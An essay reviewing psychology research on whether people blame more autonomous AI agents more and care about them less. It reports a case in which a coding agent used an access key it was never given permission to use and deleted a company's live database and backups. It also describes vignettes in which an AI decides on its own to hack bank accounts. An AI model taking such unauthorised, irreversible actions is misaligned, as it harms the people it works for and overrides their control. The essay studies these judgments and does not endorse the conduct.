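# Will more agentic AI be seen as more responsible or as more deserving of care?

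## The question, the terms and four possible answers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions with little human direction. As such systems take on more work, psychologists have begun to study how people judge them morally. People may hold an AI system responsible for what it does, and they may also think it deserves care, meaning that someone could wrong it. Greater autonomy might strengthen both judgments, only the first, only the second, or neither. The question is about perception, so the answer does not depend on whether any AI system really is responsible or can feel.

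On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Cursor was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it was working in a staging environment, where developers can test changes safely, when it hit a problem with its login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it found an access key in an unrelated file and used the key to send a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The command erased the live data and the backups in nine seconds. Railway later restored the data.

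People disagreed about who was to blame. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed, acted without permission and not understood the command. Crane mostly blamed the companies for connecting agents to live systems faster than they build safeguards. Internet users blamed Crane, according to Baba Aissa's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026). Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* expressed doubt that a chatbot can confess to anything or say accurately whose fault a mistake was. Another confession came in November 2026, when Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes and attributed it to "my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

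The same chat log also raises the question of whether anyone could have wronged the agent. The agent had apparently been working under an instruction, in capital letters and with an expletive, never to guess. Gizmodo described its reply as a chatbot "debasing and humiliating itself", language people use for a creature with feelings, but then dismissed the appearance of inner anger as untrustworthy. A person can think the agent deserves blame but can't be wronged, or that it can be wronged but doesn't deserve blame, which is how most people already think of babies.

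### The 2007 mind survey

Mind perception is psychologists' term for attributing mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. Much of the research on how people see AI starts from *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a study by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). They chose 13 characters: an adult man, an adult woman, a five-year-old girl, a five-month-old infant, a seven-week-old fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, God, a robot called Kismet, and the respondent. In each survey, respondents compared every pair of characters, 78 in all, on one question, such as which is more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen surveys were about mental capacities and six were about personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. In total, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

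The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found two clusters. Experience, the capacity to feel, included eleven capacities, such as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. Agency, the capacity to plan, act and control oneself, included seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Respondents saw ordinary adults as high in both agency and experience, and the dead woman as low in both. They saw the infant as high in experience and low in agency, and God as high in agency and low in experience. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) summarizes the result for the robot Kismet as moderate agency and low experience. Respondents knew Kismet only from a photograph and a few sentences, which *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*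 (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reprints. Kismet was designed to display emotion, and the sentences presented it as a "sociable" machine that responds to people with gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling, but respondents still attributed little emotion to it.

The survey matters to moral psychology because of two of the personal judgments. In one, respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, the answers correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience (1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relation). In the other, respondents chose which character it would be more painful to harm, and the answers correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. In Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Kurt Gray concluded that people who attribute experience to something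 grant it moral worth, and people who attribute agency to it hold it responsible.

Philosophers distinguish moral agents from moral patients. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on perceptions of AI, defines a moral agent as an entity that can do right and wrong, and a moral patient as one that can be the target of right and wrong actions. In studies of perception, moral agency means being seen as able to do right or wrong, and so as open to blame. Moral patiency means being seen as something that can be wronged, and so as deserving of care.

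The survey supports a less tidy picture than its two headline correlations suggest. The other four judgments (liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction, wanting to make it happy, thinking it has a soul) correlated with both dimensions, at between 0.38 and 0.72, and several of these look a lot like care. The link between agency and punishment is also partly circular, because agency includes the capacity for morality, which the survey worded as "telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing". And the correlations compare 13 very different characters, such as God and a frog, which differ in more than agency. The survey doesn't show what would happen to people's view of Kismet if its makers gave it more freedom to act, which is what one would want to know about AI agents.

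### How many dimensions?

In *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) found only one dimension. They had students rate the mental capacities of at least 40 entities, from a rock to Google to a teenager. A single scale, from no mind to a highly developed one, accounted for roughly 80 to 85 percent of the variation in each of their four studies. But they used only 11 capacities across those studies and acknowledge that a longer list might change the result.

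Longer lists of capacities tend to produce more dimensions. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, tested as many as 60 capacities and found three dimensions, which split into five under some conditions. He noticed that several of the 2007 capacities, including consciousness, belonged almost equally to experience and agency. In his data, the old agency dimension divided into "moral and mental regulation" (having values, deliberating, choosing) and "reality interaction" (perceiving, remembering, communicating). Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, also found three dimensions, which they called body, heart and mind. They argued that the 2007 dimensions may capture how people tell different beings apart more than how they understand mental life itself. *Perceived AGI* (2026) describes the number of dimensions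 as still "genuinely unsettled".

The exact number of dimensions matters less here than how they divide the mind and where morality falls among them. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* points out that most of the multi-dimensional models keep some contrast between bodily feeling on one side and cognition and control on the other. That contrast is enough to ask whether blame and care vary independently. The place of morality is less certain. If Malle is right, people could rate a coding agent highly for reading files and remembering instructions but deny that it has any values to regulate itself by, so greater competence might not bring more blame. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, an experiment in which people rated robots after a game, the two dimensions of 2007 reappeared, but morality grouped with experience instead of agency.

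### Three meanings of "agentic"

People in the technology industry call a system "agentic" when it acts on its own. The word easily slides between three different things.

Autonomy, in the engineering sense, is how far a system chooses its own means, or its own goals, without human control. In *Don't Blame the Bot*, the technology blogger Trent (2026) writes that programmers used to give software both the goal and the method, but now often give an agent only the goal. Autonomy in this sense is a fact about the system, which an engineer could establish for the PocketOS agent by checking what it had permission to do and which steps a human had specified.

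Perceived agency is the capacity for planning, action and self-control that people attribute to something. It depends on the observer as well as the system. In the 2007 survey, Republicans attributed less agency to the same robot than Democrats did, though this was one of 234 such comparisons, and a few differences would appear by chance. An observer of the PocketOS case might attribute a good deal of planning to the agent but very little self-control, because it broke its own rules.

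Attributing moral agency to a system requires more than perceiving it as an agent. Someone can believe that the agent worked out every move of the deletion and still not find it blameworthy. Experimenters who study how autonomy affects blame are therefore changing a description of the system, which may not change how much agency or moral agency people attribute to it.

Sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, is separate from autonomy. A story can describe an AI that chooses its own methods but feels nothing, or one that feels pain but only does what it is told. In the experiments, researchers tell participants whether a system is sentient, so nobody has to establish whether it really is.

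### Four predictions

Suppose an AI system becomes more autonomous and nothing else about it changes. The table shows four possible answers, with a plus sign for a rise, a minus sign for a fall, and a zero for little or no change.

| Prediction | Blame placed on the AI | Care for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | + | − |
| Joint-rise | + | + |
| Separate-paths | + | 0 |
| Tool | 0 | 0 |

The trade-off prediction comes from moral typecasting, a theory that Kurt Gray and Wegner tested on human targets. They proposed that people see someone either as a doer or as a receiver of good and evil, so the more someone seems like one, the less they seem like the other. If that carries over to machines, people will find it harder to see an AI agent as a victim when it visibly does things. A study in which autonomy raised blame without lowering care would be evidence against the prediction. If care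 stayed level, the result should count as evidence only if the study had enough participants to detect a modest fall.

The joint-rise prediction is that more agentic AI will be seen as both more responsible and more deserving of care, because people read autonomy as a sign of mind in general. An AI that chooses its own course starts to seem like someone who can be guilty and can also be hurt. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) made a similar prediction, that thinking of an AI as autonomous and thinking of it as sentient would both increase the mind people perceive in it. The joint-rise prediction is also consistent with people perceiving mind along a single dimension, and with the four judgments in the 2007 survey that correlated with both agency and experience. It fails if blame rises while care stays the same or falls.

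The separate-paths prediction takes the 2007 results on punishment and harm at face value. Autonomy affects only blame, and signs of feeling affect only care. The table shows only the autonomy half of this prediction; describing an AI as sentient should also raise care and leave blame unchanged. A change in care when only autonomy varies would count against the prediction, as would a change in blame when only sentience varies. However, people who read about an autonomous AI may infer that it has feelings. Care would then rise, as under the joint-rise prediction, but the cause would be perceived feeling rather than autonomy itself. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they also ask participants how much they think the AI feels.

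Another possible answer, the tool prediction, is that autonomy changes little because people focus on the humans behind the system. Trent argues that this attitude is correct because an agent cannot lose its job or answer to a regulator, and some human created the conditions for whatever it did. The reaction to Crane's post fits the prediction, although people who criticize a founder online are not a representative sample of the public. Evidence that people blame the AI itself more as its autonomy grows would count against the prediction. This would be true even if they blamed the developer or user no less, since people can blame a machine and its owner at once.

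A study that measures only blame can test the tool prediction but little else, because the other three predictions agree about blame. Researchers have to measure care to choose among those three.

### Reading the experiments

Much of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read randomly assigned versions of a short story and then judge what happened. For example, two versions of the PocketOS story could be identical except that a programmer chooses the deletion command in one and the agent chooses it in the other. Random assignment should make the two groups of readers alike on average in age, politics and feelings about technology. If the second group blames the agent more, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance, the change in wording caused it.

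Banks and Li recruited passers-by at fairs, shopping venues and a museum and gave them one of two descriptions of "Jackie", a chatbot companion, before a 15-minute conversation with it. In one description, Jackie draws on a database and has no mind or emotion. In the other, Jackie reflects, responds thoughtfully and has a "deep mind and emotion". The second description made people somewhat less skeptical that they could feel in sync with Jackie, but it did not make them expect more inspiration or personal growth from it. Banks and Li wanted to evoke thinking and feeling together, which suited their question. A test of the four predictions would need to vary autonomy and sentience separately, because otherwise nobody could tell which one caused an effect.

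Researchers often report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The ratings of AI's agency that Banks and Li collected before the conversations, on a scale from 1 to 7, had a standard deviation of 1.06, so a medium effect would be a shift of about half a point. The two groups would still overlap a great deal. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that about 69 percent of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The figure is 58 percent for a d of 0.2 and 79 percent for 0.8. With a big enough sample, even a d of 0.1 can be statistically reliable, although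 the two groups would be nearly impossible to tell apart.

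## Moral typecasting: the experiments with human targets

The trade-off prediction rests on seven studies of how people judge other people. In *Moral Typecasting* (2009), Gray and Wegner recruited participants around a university campus, in shopping centers and in train stations, and asked them to judge characters who had done good or evil or had it done to them. They tested whether seeing someone in one of these roles makes that person seem less fit for the other.

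### One doer and one receiver

According to moral typecasting theory, a moral act needs both a moral agent and a moral patient. In a theft, these are the thief and the victim. People call a missing object stolen only if they think someone took it, and they also need a victim, because taking something from nobody is just acquiring it.

If one man robs another, the second has not robbed the first, so each party to a single act has only one of the two roles. People can harm or help themselves, but Gray and Wegner treat this as an unusual case that has little effect on how people think about morality.

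The theory then claims, more contentiously, that people treat the role as a lasting feature of the person. Someone who robbed a shop last year would still seem like the sort of person who does things to others, even when he burns his own hand on a stove. Doers should therefore seem less sensitive to pain and pleasure, and victims less responsible for what they do. A doer should seem less sensitive whether he is good or evil, since a saint and a murderer occupy the same role. This is the theory's most surprising claim, because one would normally expect people to be kinder to saints.

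All this seems to conflict with the 2007 mind survey, in which agency and experience were separate dimensions. Gray and Wegner answer that separate dimensions need not be unrelated, and that one can turn the axes of the survey's map by 45 degrees. With A for perceived agency and E for perceived experience, the new axes are:

M = (A + E) / √2

T = (A − E) / √2

M measures how much mind something seems to have overall, and T measures how far it seems more like a doer than a feeler. Typecasting is movement along T. The rotation clarifies the four predictions, but it isn't evidence for the theory, because anyone can redraw any two-dimensional map this way. Solving for experience gives E = (M − T) / √2. If autonomy raises only M, perceived agency and experience both go up, as under the joint-rise prediction. If it raises only T, agency goes up and experience goes down, which is the trade-off.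 If it raises M and T by the same amount, experience stays the same, and the result looks like separate paths. So if care stays level in an experiment, autonomy may have no effect on care, or two opposite effects may have cancelled out.

### Scalding coffee and pain pills

In one study, 60 participants read about one of two men. Matthew was a grown man with the mental functioning of an eight-year-old, and Chris was an ordinary man in his twenties. In both versions, the man killed someone and stole a painting for a mafia boss, and also defused a bomb and rescued hostages for a police sergeant. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated Chris as more responsible and intentional than Matthew (5.54 against 4.25), for both the good and the bad deeds. They rated Chris as less able to feel pain and pleasure (4.28 against 5.83).

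That difference is large (Cohen's d of about 1.1). But Chris's 4.28 is barely above the middle of the scale, and it's hard to believe that participants doubted whether an ordinary man can feel pain. Perhaps they thought the question was about how strongly he would react. Matthew and Chris also differ in much more than their moral roles.

A better test compares two similar men who act differently. Michael and Jeffrey both work for an environmentally friendly company. When a new chief executive scraps its green policies, Jeffrey walks out of the meeting in protest and Michael follows him. Later, someone spills scalding coffee on both of them. Gray and Wegner asked 50 people who felt more pain, on a scale from 1 (definitely Michael) to 7 (definitely Jeffrey), with 4 for "can't decide". The average was 3.16, so Jeffrey, who led the protest, seemed to feel less pain. In an evil version, Jeffrey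 leads a push for polluting policies and fires an employee who disagrees, while Michael plays a smaller part. The average among 42 other people was 3.64.

The first shift is about 0.6 of a standard deviation and the second about 0.3. The second is interesting despite its size, because people who simply wanted wrongdoers to suffer would have picked Jeffrey as the one in more pain. Typecasting also worked in reverse. When 78 participants read that Michael was genetically more sensitive to pain than Jeffrey, they held Jeffrey slightly more responsible for a car theft the two had committed together (4.41 on the same scale).

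These are judgments about pain, and it is a further step to how people would treat someone. The last of the seven studies took that step. It featured an imaginary drug, Salinex, which caused a few minutes of pain in one version and a few minutes of pleasure in the other, with no lasting effects. Participants had three tablets to divide between two people, and they did this for every pairing of seven characters:

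- two heroes, the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa
- one villain, the serial killer Ted Bundy
- two neutral people, a high school teacher and a radiology technician
- two victims, an orphan and a woman who had suffered date rape

Participants gave the most pain to Bundy, followed by the heroes, the neutral people, and then the victims. The order for pleasure was the opposite. It is unsurprising that people would give a serial killer the pain tablets. It is more surprising that they gave more pain and less pleasure to Mother Teresa than to a radiology technician. One participant commented about the Dalai Lama, "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain."

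This result can be read in other ways. Three tablets do not divide evenly, so participants had to favor someone unless they split one. The researchers also reminded participants in the instructions that some people may be more sensitive than others, which points directly to the explanation the researchers favored. Participants might well have thought that Mother Teresa would volunteer to take the pain in someone else's place, which would be a judgment about her generosity rather than her sensitivity.

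### Why victims escape blame better than heroes

*To Escape Blame, Don't Be a Hero – Be a Victim*, a 2011 follow-up by the same two psychologists, compared how past good deeds and past suffering affect blame for a new misdeed. Past suffering reduced blame but past heroism did not, contrary to the common-sense view that good deeds count in a person's favor later. According to the typecasting theory, people already see a hero as someone who acts, so they readily see his next deed as fully his own, while they see a victim as someone who is acted upon.

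The 2009 studies include a smaller version of the same effect. In one scenario, Jeffrey hides cocaine in Michael's desk to get him fired. Later, in unrelated incidents, each man short-changes a waitress and trips, scraping his hands. Participants blamed Michael less than Jeffrey for cheating the waitress and thought he felt more pain from the fall. Both averages were only about a quarter of a point from the middle of a 7-point scale, though, so the cocaine incident had little influence on either judgment. Sympathy, or a belief that suffering drives people to misbehave, might also explain leniency toward victims.

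### Booking flights and skipping the bill

Jeffrey took the lead in the coffee studies, and leaders may simply seem tough. If so, any initiative would make someone seem less sensitive, regardless of its morality. Gray and Wegner tested this with 103 people. In one story, Jeffrey persuades Michael to leave a restaurant without paying. In the other, he persuades Michael to book particular flights for a business trip. In both stories, each man then trips and scrapes his hands on the sidewalk.

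Participants thought Jeffrey had acted more intentionally than Michael in both stories, and to about the same degree (5.51 for the restaurant and 5.30 for the flights). But they thought he felt less pain than Michael only in the restaurant story, where the average was 3.47. In the flights story, the average was 4.09, almost exactly "can't decide".

This is probably the paper's most important result for AI agents, and it comes from about 50 people per story. The flights average has a margin of error of roughly ±0.37, which just rules out a shift as large as the one in the polluting version of the coffee study, but doesn't rule out a fall of 0.2 standard deviations. The result is therefore decent evidence that initiative alone has a smaller effect than wrongdoing, and weak evidence that it has no effect.

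A companion study compared Michael, now a software CEO who had worked his way up from the mail room, with Jeffrey, now a secret psychopath working in a nursing home. Participants rated Michael as more powerful, determined, daring and dominant, and Jeffrey as more capable of evil. They thought a murderer on the loose was more likely to kill Michael. Gray and Wegner count this as further evidence that moral agency matters and general agency doesn't. It's less convincing than the flights study, because participants might expect a psychopath to be better at surviving a murderer, whatever they think about his capacity to suffer.

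### Replications and failures

FORRT's *Moral typecasting*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one replication, from a large 2018 project called Many Labs 2. It succeeded, with an effect size of d = 0.95, compared with 0.80 in the original study. However, it tested whether people hold an adult who harms a baby more responsible than a baby who harms an adult. Almost any theory of blame would predict that, including theories in which the baby's vulnerability plays no role.

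The surprising results about heroes and coffee need replication more. *A Registered Replication Report for the moral typecasting effect*, which Xiao wrote in 2020 before collecting any data, proposes larger replications of several of the studies. Xiao considered the originals too small, objected to measuring each judgment with a single rating, and thought the claim that good and evil work alike needed a fuller test.

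Another weakness is that Gray and Wegner often made participants compare two people directly. They reported that some of the effects had been harder to detect in pretesting without a comparison. Typical vignette experiments offer no such comparison. An effect that only appears when people must choose between Michael and Jeffrey may be too small to matter when they judge one person or machine at a time.

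The most direct challenge to moral typecasting is that wrongdoers may not seem like agents. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, point out that the 2009 studies mostly measured agency by asking about intention, blame and praise. Blame is better understood as a consequence of perceiving agency, and people sometimes blame others for acting thoughtlessly. The database deletion at PocketOS could be an example, if people blame the coding agent for lacking self-control.

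Khamitov and colleagues measured agency with the capacities from the 2007 survey, such as planning. In their first study, 60 Americans read about John, a 23-year-old who either mugged people at night, gave food and shelter to people in need, or worked in retail. Across six studies, participants saw less agency in harmful characters than in neutral or benevolent ones, and thought the harmful characters less deserving of protection from harm. The pattern held for harmful corporations too. This appeared to be mainly because people inferred poor reasoning from the bad behavior, and less because they wanted the offender punished.

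This is a serious problem for the idea that doing evil makes someone seem like a more capable agent. It's less of a problem for the idea that doing evil makes someone seem more blameworthy and less of a victim, since people can blame the mugger heavily while thinking him stupid. But it does offer a rival explanation of why people care less about wrongdoers, which psychologists call dehumanization: the wrongdoer loses moral standing because he seems less of an agent, rather than losing sympathy because he seems too much of one, as in typecasting. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) also reports dehumanization, of harmful robots. Since both accounts predict that people will care less about villains, finding that they do can't show which account is right. Heroes are a better test, because dehumanization gives no reason for people to care less about them.

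### Intelligence as a reason to care

Sytsma and Machery (2012), in *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, argue that agency can itself be a reason to care about something. By agency they mean complexity of thought and way of life, including language and culture. Utilitarians such as Bentham based moral standing on the capacity to suffer, while Kant based it on rationality. Sytsma and Machery propose that ordinary people use both cues independently, and that each philosophical tradition has developed one of them.

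In their experiments, as described in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology* (Theriault and Young, 2014), people judged whether lethal experiments on various creatures would be acceptable. People objected more if monkeys could feel, and the monkeys' agency made no difference. For a newly discovered race of aliens, people objected more if the aliens had agency, and whether they could feel made no difference. For a single alien, agency mattered again and feeling had a small effect.

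Theriault and Young suggest a reason agency might work this way. If a rational being complains of mistreatment, others have to either address the complaint or justify ignoring it. Parents, by contrast, can comfortably overrule a child who says that eating broccoli is mistreatment. On this view, people respect a rational being's wishes without needing to feel its pain.

Agency raises care in Sytsma and Machery's experiments and lowers it in the typecasting experiments, but both findings could be true because the experiments tested different kinds of agency. Sytsma and Machery's aliens had complex minds but hadn't done anything good or bad, and they were already in the position of victims. Jeffrey, in the typecasting experiments, had left a restaurant without paying. The measures also differ, because someone can think it very wrong to kill an alien without thinking that the alien is especially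 sensitive to pain. People may care more about intelligent beings and yet think that those who do good or evil are harder to hurt. The alien experiments do rule out the broader claim that any kind of agency reduces sympathy for a being.

The effect of intelligence may also depend on who has it. White and Schaller found that people granted fewer moral rights to young children who seemed more cognitively capable, and judged their misbehavior more harshly. People granted more rights to adults who seemed more capable, and judged them less harshly. Only the result for children fits the trade-off between responsibility and rights. Perhaps people protect children partly because they are helpless, so a capable child loses some of that protection, while adults' rights don't depend on being helpless. It isn't obvious which pattern people would apply to a machine.

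### What the theory predicts for AI

Ladak, Harris and Anthis, in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, take typecasting to imply that signs of agency, including autonomy, may lower people's moral concern for an AI. But the 2009 experiments don't show that autonomy alone has this effect. People saw Jeffrey as less sensitive when he had done something right or wrong, but not when he had taken charge of booking flights. Many companies want AI agents to do tasks like booking flights without supervision.

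Typecasting can reduce care for an AI only if three conditions hold. First, someone must have been helped or harmed, or the AI must have done something that people regard as right or wrong. Second, people must see the AI, rather than its developer or user, as the doer. Third, they must already have believed that it had some capacity to suffer, or there is nothing to reduce. Autonomy matters mostly for the second condition, because people more readily see a system as the doer if it chose its own course than if it followed instructions.

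| What people learn about the AI | Responsibility | Sensitivity to harm |
|---|---|---|
| It books a trip without supervision | No moral act to judge | No change |
| It chooses to harm someone | Higher | Lower |
| It chooses to rescue someone | Higher | Lower |
| Someone deliberately mistreats it | Lower | Higher |

The trade-off prediction is therefore too broad if it means that every increase in autonomy reduces care. An experiment that describes an AI as more autonomous but includes no moral act isn't a strict test of typecasting. Finding that care stayed level wouldn't refute the theory. A rise in care would support joint-rise or the alien results, but it still wouldn't show what happens when the AI does something wrong.

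The rescue row is the most informative, because an AI that saves a life should get more praise yet seem less vulnerable, which few people would expect without the theory. The mistreatment row follows from the idea that a cruel act needs a victim. On this view, as Küster and Swiderska (2020) explain in *Seeing the mind of robots*, deliberate harm should make people see more mind in something whose mind is borderline. They found that harm did increase the mind people attributed to robots.

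There are good reasons to doubt that the human results would transfer to machines, even in the right kind of story. The targets in the 2009 studies were all human, so participants assumed that Jeffrey could feel pain and judged only how much. When they thought the Dalai Lama could take the pain, they were judging his toughness. When people deny pain to a machine, they usually mean that it can't feel at all, and they can believe this without typecasting. A lack of visible emotion might even lead people to see a machine as a doer before it has done anything. Salerno (2025) similarly predicted that people who show too little emotion when calling the emergency services would seem more capable of being the perpetrator and less capable of being the victim.

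Typecasting could also be hard to detect in AI because the ratings may start too low. Chris averaged 4.28 for pain and pleasure on a scale that starts at 1, so his rating could have fallen much further. An AI that people see as unfeeling, as they did Kismet, might start at 1.5. Its rating could then fall by at most half a point however badly it behaved, and an experiment could easily miss so small a change. If an AI did something terrible and its rating for pain stayed the same, typecasting might not apply to machines, or the rating might have been too low to fall noticeably.

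The problem is probably less severe for questions about what an AI deserves. Theriault and Young review research in which people readily say that a corporation believes something but hesitate to say that it feels depressed. Yet Khamitov and colleagues found that harmful corporations lost moral standing. People can apparently grant something moral protection, and withdraw it, even if they don't think it feels much. A fair test of typecasting for AI would ask about both the AI's capacity for pain and the protection it deserves, and would start with a system that participants already believe can feel. Each participant would then read that it chose to harm someone, to rescue someone, or to book a flight.

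## Who is blamed when an AI chooses the means: the bank-hacking experiments

Moral typecasting can reduce care for an AI only if people see the AI, rather than its user or developer, as the one who did wrong. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested when people see it that way, through five online experiments with British and American participants. All five used variants of one story. In the basic version, a man called Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself that the best way is to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank. The bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

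Participants rated how much blame the AI and Brown each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100. They also rated how much each had caused the losses and how well each could have foreseen them. The 50 people in the first experiment blamed the AI much more than Brown (78.4 against 45.0). Intent or foresight came up in 26 percent of their explanations, autonomy in 20 percent, and a broken norm in 18 percent.

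### Following orders, choosing the means, choosing the goal

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. About 160 people each read one of three versions:

- The AI follows orders. Brown tells it to get money by breaking into accounts at the bank, and it does.
- The AI chooses the means. Brown asks only for money, as in the basic version.
- The AI chooses the goal and the means. Brown mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign but doesn't ask the AI to do anything. The AI infers that money would bring influence and decides to hack the bank.

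| Version | Blame on the AI | Blame on the user |
|---|---|---|
| The AI follows orders | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The AI chooses the means | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chooses the goal and the means | 73.2 | 49.4 |

People blamed the AI 26 points more when it chose the means, a large effect (d of about 0.9). Blame stayed at that level when the AI also chose the goal. With just over 50 people per version, the margin of error on this second comparison is about 11 points either way, so a modest further rise could have gone undetected, but another rise as large as the first would have shown up.

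The plateau makes sense if people blame whoever decides to commit the crime. The AI makes that decision whether Brown asked it for money or it wanted money for itself, and wanting money isn't wrong. The scale had room for a higher score, since participants in a later experiment gave 94 to a human who did the same thing. But the story also describes the AI's ambition as an "emergent" pattern that the chat with Brown set off, and some readers may have taken this for a malfunction. That would have lowered the AI's blame while its autonomy raised it.

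Brown's score in the last row is strange because people blamed him as much as when he had asked for money, even though he only talked about his plans. The standard deviation was 35, compared with about 29 if answers were spread evenly over the whole scale, so many people must have blamed him very little and many others a great deal.

### Brown's guilt changes too

Brown's intent changes along with the AI's autonomy. When the AI follows orders, he is described as "malicious" and demands a crime. When the AI chooses the means, he is innocent and makes a vague request. This explains why his blame fell by 37 points. It might also explain part of the rise in the AI's blame, if people tend to excuse everyone else when a story has an obvious villain.

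The plateau makes this worry more serious. Participants blamed the AI no more when it chose both the goal and the means than when it chose only the means, and Brown is innocent in both versions. So the experiment found an effect of autonomy only where Brown's guilt also changed.

Two more stories would help show whether the AI's autonomy or the user's guilt matters more. In the first, a criminal user tells the AI to steal money by any method it chooses. In the second, an innocent user gives exact instructions that turn out to drain other people's accounts. People should blame the AI more in the first story if autonomy matters more, and more in the second if the user's guilt does.

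Other researchers have changed a machine's autonomy without changing what the humans do. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) had 282 people read about an armed military robot that fatally shoots a girl during a raid, in unclear circumstances. The robot was either more or less sophisticated, differing in its sensors, its ability to navigate and track targets, and how closely a human oversaw it. In both versions, an officer ordered its deployment and an operator carried out the order. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the more sophisticated robot's blame at 3.5 and the less sophisticated one's at 2.9 (d = 0.33). They rated the officer's and the operator's blame at about 5 in both versions.

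Even a label affects blame. In two further experiments by Dawtry and Callan, participants read about workplace and other accidents involving either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine", with everything else the same. They blamed the robot about 0.3 points more on the same 7-point scale. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* also describes an earlier experiment by Kim and Hinds, in which people gave a robot more blame or credit for a task's outcome if it behaved autonomously, even when that behavior hadn't directly contributed to the outcome.

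So autonomy probably does raise blame by itself, but by less than the bank-hacking scores suggest. The effect was less than half as large when the humans' behavior stayed constant, although the effects aren't strictly comparable because sophistication isn't quite the same as autonomy and an accident differs from a robbery.

### When the AI gives the orders

Carro and Lagnado's third experiment swapped the roles. Now the AI makes the request and Brown hacks the bank. Combined with the second experiment, this gives blame scores for a human and an AI that did the same thing:

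| What the party did | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack the bank when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every row. The gap was widest, at 40 points, when the hacker was following orders. An order from an AI lowered Brown's blame only slightly, from 94 to 87, but an order from Brown lowered the AI's blame a good deal. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human could have refused, while an AI seems to be under its user's control.

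The gap shrinks to 20 points when the party chooses to hack the bank. Autonomy therefore seems to make people judge an AI more as they would judge a person, though still more leniently. However, the human and AI scores in each row come from different experiments, so random assignment doesn't ensure that the groups were alike, and the participants' average ages were about 45 and 38. The wording also differs slightly, since the AI that orders the hack is "rogue" and the human is "malicious".

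### The developer, and the two halves of an agent

The fourth experiment also included the company that developed the AI, as most real cases do. In the version where the AI followed orders, the developer knew from its own security tests that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chose the means, the developer had failed to run adequate tests, and Brown had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

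| Version | User | Developer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI follows orders | 88 | 78 | 49 |
| The AI chooses the means | 36 | 82 | 68 |

The AI's scores are close to those without a developer in the story (47 and 74), and neither difference is statistically reliable. Brown's score for the vague request fell from 50 to 36, even though the story now gave him an extra fault. So adding the developer shifted blame away from Brown rather than the AI. In their discussion, Carro and Lagnado describe the AI as significantly more blameworthy when it chose the means, but this is true only in comparison with Brown. The developer got more blame than the AI, and that difference was statistically reliable.

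This result also helps address the problem of Brown's guilt. If people excused the AI whenever a story included a guilty human, the developer should have lowered the AI's score by more than five points. The reassurance is only partial because a company that cuts corners is less guilty than a man who orders a bank robbery.

Some philosophers worry that autonomous systems will create many responsibility gaps, which are cases where an AI acts so independently that it seems unfair to hold any human responsible. Carro and Lagnado's participants readily blamed a human, though this doesn't settle whether the philosophers are right.

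The fifth experiment split the AI into a language model, which interprets the request and plans the steps, and an agentic tool, which carries them out. When Brown ordered the hack, people blamed the two parts about equally (48 and 50). When he asked only for money, they gave the language model 70 and the tool 79. The tool received more blame even though the language model directed it to hack the accounts. This may be because the tool was closer to the harm and acted "autonomously" in the story. In the PocketOS case, the same pattern would mean slightly more blame for Cursor, the coding agent, than for the Claude model it ran on.

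Splitting the AI also reduced the blame on Brown for his vague request, from 50 to 28, although his actions were the same. People apparently adjust how much they blame one party according to how many others are in the story, even when they rate each party on a separate scale and so don't have to.

### Why an AI can score 68 or 8

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blamed AI far less. In her first experiment, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas and an algorithm that put high-status people first in line for Covid vaccines. When they divided 100 points of responsibility among four parties, the programmer got an average of 40.5, the company 34.8, the government 16.9 and the AI 7.8.

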